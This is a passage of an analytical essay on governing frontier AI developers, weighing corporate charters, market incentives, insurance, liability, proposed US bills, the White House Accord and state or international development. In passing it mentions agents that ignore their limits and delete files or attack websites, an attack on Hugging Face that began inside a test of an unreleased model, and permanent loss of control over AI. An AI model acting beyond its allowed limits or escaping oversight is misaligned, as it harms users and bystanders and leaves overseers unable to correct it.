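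The *Harvard Law Review* chapter draws two lessons about board design from studies of foundation-owned companies. These companies resist the profit motive better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, and they flourish when those directors think of themselves as something like owners. OpenAI's Foundation lacks that distance because its board and the company's have nearly the same members. Anthropic's trustees have more distance, but they serve one-year terms and may not stay long enough to feel like owners.

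The comparison is weakest on capital. An owner that won't give up control and dislikes debt has to fund the company's growth mainly from profits, which can work for a brewer. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures that Lévesque cites from its filing, and it was still committing to far larger spending. Special voting shares let OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of the company without losing their guardians. However, OpenAI's Foundation holds only about a quarter of the company, and the other owners expect a return, whereas a Danish foundation has no owners who can demand dividends.

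### Do all three companies choose money?

Lévesque finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", which she blames on the constant need to raise money. The companies' conduct only partly supports her finding.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared fairly directly on military work, because all three have faced the same customer. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI partnered with the defence company Anduril to work on stopping enemy drones, and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Mukunda recounts in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата* that Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons and ended up in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was not refusing military work in general, and Mukunda also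 mentions reports that American forces used its systems in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's refusal and its decision to hold back Mythos are both evidence against the word "any" in Lévesque's claim. A defender of Lévesque could reply that both decisions helped Anthropic recruit staff and win over cautious customers. That may be true, but if every costly act of restraint is treated as a way to make money, no evidence could count against the claim.

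OpenAI's record fits her argument better. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced personalised advertising in January 2026, after two years of insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI. OpenAI could answer that advertising pays for free access, which spreads the benefits of AI more widely. But that was equally true while it was rejecting advertising, and the amount of money it needed had since changed. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against her argument, but less strongly, because the company also had commercial reasons for it.

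Lévesque makes a more careful claim in *Coming Soon*, that corporate structure alone does not force companies to live up to their missions. The evidence supports this much better. The business judgment rule would have protected Anthropic's managers if they had refused the Pentagon at an ordinary company. Google, which has no special structure, published a safety framework much like those of the other two companies. Where the three differ, the beliefs of the people in charge explain at least as much as the legal form does.

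Her claim is also strongest for the largest decisions. All three companies have at some point sacrificed something on a product or contract, but none has turned down the capital that keeps it at the front of the race. Accepting that capital does more than any single release to determine how much pressure a company will face later.

### DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind might have had a special structure too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It had been paying for DeepMind's heavy losses and had little reason to give away what it had bought. Founders who want to protect a mission have the most bargaining power before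 they take the money, but DeepMind's founders sought that protection afterwards.

Elon Musk's xAI gave up the legal status that protected its social mission. Musk founded the company in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada's version of the form. In 2024, while well-known investors were reportedly considering a funding round, JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* raised the possibility that they had overlooked xAI's ability to pursue social goals as well as returns. But CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The change had gone almost unnoticed for more than a year.

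Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of PBCs "ethics-washing", and xAI is the best example of this. A founder who controls the votes can usually drop PBC status as easily as he adopted it. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of stockholders to approve such a change. OpenAI's mission is harder to drop because its Foundation must consent to any change, a requirement that came from the deal with the attorneys general and not from PBC law.

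## Would market incentives and liability do better?

Founders can usually abandon a social purpose, but they still need customers to sell AI to, and most need other people's money to build it. Relying on markets is attractive because customers, lenders and insurers can press a company to be careful whatever its founders believe, and they don't have to care about humanity to do so. A business that loses money when a chatbot misleads someone has a reason to choose a more reliable one. A lender should prefer a careful borrower, because it gains nothing extra if a gamble succeeds and may lose its loan if the gamble fails. An insurer can charge more for a riskier model.

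### Why business customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

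A business's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the total safety training behind the model it uses. The first term, a, is the cost that training doesn't affect. The second term is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, where b sets the size of that cost and β sets how quickly it falls as N grows. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the second term. A safer model therefore saves the business money, and the provider can take part of the saving by charging a higher fee.

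A provider can capture only part of the savings its training creates for customers. Suppose ten agencies would each save $1 million if the provider did $6 million of extra training. A provider that captures half of the $10 million in savings gets $5 million, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't do the training. With twenty agencies it would get $10 million and go ahead, because the same training serves every customer. The ten agencies would gain by paying for the training together, but each bargains alone.

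Competition leads each business to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. With ten businesses selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, his formulas imply twice as much training as would maximise combined profit.

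More competition does not necessarily make AI safer, because it also shrinks each business's sales, and so the amount it saves by preventing accidents. In the same example, if the businesses do the final training themselves, increasing their number from two to ten cuts total investment in safety by a third and raises the accident cost per sale by half. When the provider charges by the amount of text processed, it also invests less in safety as its customers' products become more alike and compete more closely. It invests more if it charges a flat subscription, because charging by use makes businesses sell less and leaves less profit to share.

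Tsoy then considers what regulators could add. Auditing finished products against a minimum standard makes them safer if the standard is higher than what businesses already achieve. Auditing the provider's model may do less, because businesses respond by cutting their own training. Unless the provider has to exceed the level businesses would have reached anyway, the audit saves money but prevents no accidents. Fines raise b, which leads to more training, but they reduce profits, and very strict rules could drive businesses to stop using AI. Subsidies avoid that problem, but taxpayers fund them. They should go to the businesses if the businesses do the final training, and otherwise to the provider.

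Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider charges the businesses more.

The model assumes perfect enforcement and a single provider, though Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which fees fall and safety stays the same. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model supports only the claim that profit can reduce ordinary errors, not the much broader claim that it can make AGI safe.

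### Insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors

Customers often can't judge a model's safety for themselves. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four ways in which others could do it for them: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. They value an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is its risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project should return $100 million, σ is $60 million and λ is 0.5. It is worth $70 million. An audit that reduced σ to $20 million would raise the value to $90 million, so the investor would pay up to $20 million for it.

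An insurer can reward care by charging safer customers less and refusing to cover the riskiest. When premiums for American commercial property rose, owners fitted new roofs to get better terms. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes insurers that simulate an AI model's errors before they cover it, which amounts to an audit. But the policies are small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million.

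The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it is in policies that don't mention AI. An insurer that hasn't priced a risk can't reward anyone for reducing it, and many insurers now want to stop covering AI risk instead. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by mid-2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the standard wording can remove cover for injuries and property damage. A company without cover still has a reason to avoid accidents it would have to pay for, but no longer has an insurer checking its work.

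A larger insurance market would not necessarily slow AI development. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build one because he thinks insurance would speed up AI adoption. Insurance could make each use of AI safer while greatly increasing the number of uses.

Auditing is further along, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to let outside evaluators in. But a company that invites its auditors can also limit what they see. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill, proposed by Anthropic, that would require the largest developers to undergo regular reviews by registered evaluators. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the government.

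Large buyers can set their own conditions. NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo programme forced its suppliers to make more reliable equipment, and the Pentagon makes contractors meet graded standards of cybersecurity. Tomei and colleagues found an urgent need for similar public standards for AI outside defence. In November 2026, Baker Botts was still advising companies to raise safety testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers, which suggests that many contracts don't yet cover them. Buyers have had more success getting developers to promise compensation. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

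Due diligence, the investigation investors make before they commit money, is the least convincing of the four so far. Tomei and colleagues cite the pressure investors put on BP to disclose its risks and improve safety, but that pressure followed the company's 2010 oil spill, which cost it $65 billion. According to Todd Underwood, investment managers showed little interest in governance before Anthropic's share offering.

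### What buyers will not pay for

NASA demanded reliable equipment because a failure would kill its own astronauts. A bank likewise has good reason to pay for an AI that doesn't lose its clients' money, but it has almost no reason to pay for an AI that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

Suppose a safeguard against such weapons costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, 1% of which would fall on the developer's customers. Even if all the customers cooperated, they would offer no more than $10 million. The formula from Tomei and colleagues also omits harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it, because E(X) otherwise counts only private returns. A project can therefore endanger millions of people without losing any of its risk-adjusted value. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

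Some kinds of safety protect both customers and strangers. An agent that ignores its limits might delete a customer's files or attack a stranger's website, so customers who insist on obedient agents also protect strangers. This is probably the best argument that markets will help keep advanced AI under control. But an obedient agent is also useful to a customer who wants to attack the website. And if a developer keeps a model for its own research, there are no customers to insist that it be obedient.

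### The limit set by a company's assets

Liability gives outsiders a claim on the developer, so the developer has to consider their losses as well as its customers'. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the whole amount. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

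Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 billion. A developer with $1 trillion in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay at most $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion on removing the risk, although society would gain from spending up to $100 billion.

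A company with assets A and a probability p of causing harm H expects to pay at most p times the smaller of H and A. The table applies this to a company with $1 trillion in assets and three risks with the same expected harm.

| Chance of disaster | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Most the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
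| 0.1% | $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Liability therefore works fully against the smallest of these disasters and hardly at all against the largest. A real developer could probably pay less than $1 trillion, because its shares would be worth little after it caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's reserves before its share offering, about $132 billion, would cover just over 1% of a $10 trillion loss.

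### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

In the United States, a person injured by an AI system usually has to show that the developer was at fault. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes this rule for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks this combination makes AI most dangerous. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so his rule would leave it under existing law.

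Aguirre would have the law treat building or running such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop developing a system that posed a high risk to the public.

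A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a set amount of computing power. Every exemption except the computing limit would require a safety case approved by a government agency or an accredited auditor. These exemptions may do more good than the damages, because they give developers a reason to prove safety before anyone gets hurt. They also bring the scheme close to a licensing system.

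Amodei's recent proposals for AI legislation are less demanding than strict liability. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants developers to remain liable under existing law even when they comply with new safety rules, but it does not mention strict liability.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last is plausible because a developer that must pay for a customer's misuse of its model may prefer to run that kind of business itself. Joint liability eases this problem slightly, since the customer is also liable for the harm. The worry about open-source AI is also reasonable, because a developer that gives a model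 away can neither supervise its users nor charge them for the risk. Aguirre's exemption for models that use little computing power would protect small projects but not the most powerful open models. That may be a strength of the proposal, because nobody can recall those models once they are public.

The objection that strict liability might not work is harder to answer, because a company can still owe more in damages than it can pay. Criminal penalties help, since a director can go to prison however little money the company has left. But prosecutors would have to prove gross negligence or worse, and a director who had followed normal industry practice might well escape conviction.

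The usual reply is compulsory insurance. In the example, the developer would have to insure the other $9 trillion of harm. At a 1% risk, a fair premium would be $90 billion, which brings the developer's expected cost back to the full $100 billion. But a seller would be hard to find. Munich Re's limit would have to be 180,000 times higher to cover that sum, and George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that even cover worth billions "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable accidents extended to the insurance industry as a whole.

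A law that required insurance no developer could get would amount to a ban. Aguirre might not mind, as he hopes developers will avoid building full AGI until they can make it safe. But passing the ban openly would be more honest, and a legislature that did not want a ban would probably set the required cover far below the possible harm. Requiring any amount of cover would still help a little, as would Tan's idea of making developers post collateral in advance.

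Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors in such a bond lose some or all of what they lent if a specified disaster happens. This could spread large losses beyond the insurance industry. But investors would need a credible estimate of the risk, and they would not cover a disaster that destroyed the financial system. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses instead. That would remove the incentive liability is supposed to create, unless the government charged a premium that rose with the danger.

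Courts could also award much higher damages for small accidents that show the risk of a larger one. Suppose there are 100 accidents that do $1 billion of damage each for every disaster that does $10 trillion. Adding $90 billion to the damages for each small accident would make up for the $9 trillion that the developer could never pay after the disaster. The developer would need no insurer and would still be solvent when the first damages came due. But this works only if smaller accidents usually come before disasters, and if courts can estimate how likely a small accident was to become a huge one.

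David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested using liability insurance to put pressure on executives. An insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would make a report hard to ignore, but it would also give executives a reason to discourage staff from writing one.

Aguirre concedes that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public. He wants liability alongside regulation and limits on computing power, partly because legislators could adopt it sooner.

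Bloomberg Law's article points out that most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic. Markets and liability can limit these accidents even without a socially minded developer, as long as victims can trace the damage to a company that can afford to compensate them. Examples include bad advice, unauthorised payments, injuries from robots and many cyberattacks. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would cost far more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of paying damages covers only a small part of the danger. Restraint then depends on someone who has the power to stop the project and cares about the harm that damages wouldn't cover.

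## Would state control or public development do better?

A government can order a company to stop work even if the company could not pay much in damages. It can also give the same order to every developer in the country, whereas OpenAI's certificate of incorporation binds only OpenAI, and Anthropic's trust has no authority over Google.

State control can mean laws for private developers, a national project that builds AGI for the government, or a public laboratory that several countries share. Laws let companies keep competing but change what they can gain by hurrying. A national project replaces those companies with a single developer, which then competes with other countries. A shared laboratory could remove much of the reason to race, but only if the countries that would otherwise compete join it.

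### How a law changes the incentive to race

In the simplified version of Tan's game, a developer that is certain its rival will race expects to lose 160 by racing too and 200 by holding back, so it races. If a law fined developers 50 for racing, that developer would expect to lose 210 by racing and still 200 by holding back. Both developers would then hold back, and neither would lose anything. Any fine above 40 would have the same effect. This threshold is half the expected value of the prize and doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be.

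The fine does have to grow with what the developer stands to gain, and American proposals look weak on this point. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would fine a developer up to $10 million per violation for each day it defied an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic took in more than $180 million a day in the third quarter. A developer that thought AGI was worth trillions could pay the fine and carry on. However, wilful violations would also be a crime, which executives would find harder to disregard than a fine.

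A national law also doesn't bind foreign developers. An American developer that has to hold back while a foreign one races is in the worst position in the game. With these figures, a government that cared only about its own side should still order restraint unless it thought the foreign rival was more than 75% likely to race. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Anyone who shares his estimate of those states will want laws that slow American companies a little without stopping them.

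### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Congress has not passed any of them.

| Bill | What the government could block | Who examines the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency (July version) | Private verifiers with a government licence |
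| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, the largest developers would each hire a verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would weigh these for society as a whole rather than for the owners. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to spend six more months on testing, this standard limits the chance of an accident to 0.5%, while the owners would have accepted 2%. But a verifier that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to please it, and the bill itself would require Congress's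 auditors to report each year on whether verifiers were still independent.

The government could step in only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Commerce Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits make sense for a sudden emergency but fit less well with a danger that builds up over years, with no clear point at which it becomes imminent.

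Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Requiring approval for release does less to control models that a company keeps for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and models would have to meet standards that the government set. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research. No company charter contains anything like this, and OpenAI's safety clause leaves the pace of development to its directors. (A narrower bill, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes, would only have the government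 track how well AI systems can develop their successors.)

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that its limits could arrive too late. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. By then, according to OpenAI's forecast, AI might be able to do AI research without people.

The way a law is drafted can also leave gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would apparently not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

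### Whether Congress will act

The November midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any of these bills still needs Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Her co-sponsor Sara Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

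President Trump is unlikely to help restrain AGI development. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

The companies' support for regulation is uneven. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later Amodei proposed much tougher rules, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop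 the next one. Perhaps the criticism changed his mind. Either way, Anthropic lobbied for lighter rules than some of its critics thought safe, despite its social purpose, so legislators have no reason to let mission-led companies draft the law.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has suggested requiring every AI company by law to have a social purpose. Under her framework, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Boards would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Socially minded governance usually puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but this framework would avoid that by applying the same rules to every rival. The new directors could still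 lose every vote, much as Christiano and Kolter can at OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework, which is not yet a bill, doesn't define an "AI company".

### The White House Accord

The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Vice President Vance stressed when it unveiled its Accord on September 29, 2026 (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord, promising internal controls, internal safety teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that carry out the controls. Trump called the agreement morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

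The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They agreed to form their safety teams, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then each company will also "aim to have" a board committee review whether it is complying, according to the White House, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

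The Accord is better than a promise by one company because six competitors are taking the same steps together, so none of them falls behind by complying. It may also help them see what the others are doing, and secrecy helps make restraint unstable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the Accord does not change the payoffs. A company that broke its word would lose some goodwill but pay no fine. In a letter published by ARI (2026) before the Accord, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory standards, arguing that voluntary ones reach only as far as the companies allow. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

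### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The original project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion at the time. A modern version would avoid both Gans's break-even constraint and amoral drift, because it would not need customers or investors.

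A state-run project might still race harder than private companies do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows its own capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing with an enmity of 0.4 (and μ = 1, as before). Their safety level is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the American government merges its four companies and enmity stays the same, both remaining teams choose total safety. But governments competing for military power may well be more hostile than companies competing for customers. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster goes back to 50%.

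The history of the atomic bomb supports the worry about enmity. Physicists urged the United States to start work on a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb project, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is usually remembered as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. The project's secrecy did not reassure the Soviet Union or keep out its spies, who helped it test its own bomb in 1949. Katzke and Futerman describe the contest over AGI as a trust dilemma, which suggests that a national project would do damage as soon as a government announced it, because other countries would conclude that restraint was over.

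The United States has not nationalised AGI development. Its nearest programme is the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 order that directs the Energy Department and other agencies to adopt AI for science. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that the first official meeting included 24 technology companies, among them Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The government has compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission relies on private developers. It gives them another large customer and takes no safety decisions away from them.

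### Laboratories that countries share

Gans wanted any government effort to be global, and CERN and Intelsat are two familiar precedents. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 European member states. Its members pay for it in proportion to their national incomes. Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964, built and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites.

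A joint project deals directly with the fear of coming second. It could make Tan's remedy of sharing the prize more believable, because members would agree on the shares beforehand and have their own staff on site. A winner would then find it harder to cut them out, though the host country could still seize the computers.

CERN is the more popular comparison but probably the worse one. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Publishing particle physics results is harmless, but publishing the design of a dangerous AGI would make it available to everyone. CERN's members also had little to gain by leaving and finding a particle on their own, whereas a country that left an AGI project might hope for a decisive advantage.

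Intelsat dealt with a technology that had obvious commercial and strategic value. Votes followed investment, and the American member began with about 61% of both. That made the arrangement acceptable to the country with the best rockets, but it also gave that country control. Under the later, permanent agreements, members had to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system that might harm it economically, a modest constraint on rivals that no company's charter could impose. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik. An AGI project that the United States dominated and China refused to join would have the same defect, and in Tan's game one determined outsider is enough to restart the race.

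### What public laboratories have built so far

Public institutions can already train large language models. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model whose data sources, training methods and code anyone can inspect. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

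By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The FRONTIER Act would count a model as "frontier" only above 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many.

Other governments have tried similar projects. A research institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on Amazon's cloud, which shows that a publicly funded model can still depend on a private supplier. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that started work in 2025, has a budget of €37.4 million. If Anthropic spread its promised $500 billion of computing evenly over ten years, that budget would cover less than half a day of it. CERN's annual budget would cover about two weeks, and the European Union's €20 billion fund for very large AI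 computing centres, announced in 2025, would cover less than six months.

Rich states can afford to spend on the frontier scale, so these gaps reflect political choices as much as ability. Current public models are too small to preempt a private developer, and no company needs to slow down for fear of losing to one. A cautious public entrant might change its rivals' behaviour, but only if it had a real chance of winning. Current public models are more useful for teaching researchers outside the companies how large models work, and governments need such people to check what developers tell them.

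### When a government wanted fewer limits

Arguments for state control usually assume that the state will be more careful than private companies. In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in the year Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded that AI suppliers allow every lawful use. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not yet adapted to this. He also argued that current models were not reliable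 enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government, nobody elected Amodei, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a company how it reads its terms of service. But if the department did not want either use, it had little to lose by leaving the two exceptions in the contract.

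On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day and said it contained similar protections. Anthropic sued. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related one. As late as July, the Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described Hegseth as still annoyed.

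Gans's model predicts roughly this outcome. A developer that refuses to sell a product leaves the customer to a rival, and the customer here was a state with unusual power to punish the refusal. Anthropic kept to its purpose and suffered some harm for it, but it could not control how the military used other companies' models. An ordinary law restricting autonomous weapons would have bound every supplier and the Pentagon.

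The dispute also bears on the concentration of power. A national project would have had no outside company to refuse the government. Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and enough of those people refusing has sometimes stopped an abuse. Whoever controlled AGI might need far fewer of them. A company that controlled it would be dangerous for the same reason, but a state already has an army, police and the power to tax, and AGI could remove one of the few limits it still faces, its need for people's cooperation.

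Governments can also use safety powers as leverage over companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a standoff with Anthropic that summer by lifting its export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A government that is angry with a company for one reason can find another reason to block its models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would guard against this by making its emergency orders, which courts could review, the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The dispute is therefore a better argument against a national project, or against broad official discretion, than against regulation in general.

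### China's mixture of control and ambition

China's approach to AI looks more like a state directing a commercial race than like a Manhattan Project, though American opponents of a slowdown often treat the country as a single competitor. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It gave companies and the market the main role in choosing technologies, while calling for closer cooperation between civilian and military research. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since built many of the country's strongest models.

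China also had binding rules on generative AI well before the United States had a serious federal bill. Its 2023 interim measures require a security assessment and registration of the algorithm before a company offers the public a service that could shape opinion. The measures show how far a state's idea of safety can differ from an AI researcher's, since Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that encourages people to overthrow the state. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train an extremely dangerous model for internal use without breaking these rules. The SAFE AI Act is meant to close the same gap in America.

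Later documents pay more attention to catastrophe. The second version of China's AI safety governance framework, from September 2025, discusses the loss of human control, though the framework is guidance rather than law. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Critics can reasonably suspect that China wants influence over the rules more than restraint. But these texts give at least some reason to doubt that China will race whatever others do, and American arguments for hurrying require being close to certain that it will. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary. An agreement between the two countries would still need a way to check what happens inside laboratories, and neither country's published rules yet allow the other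 to do so.

### The case for letting companies lead

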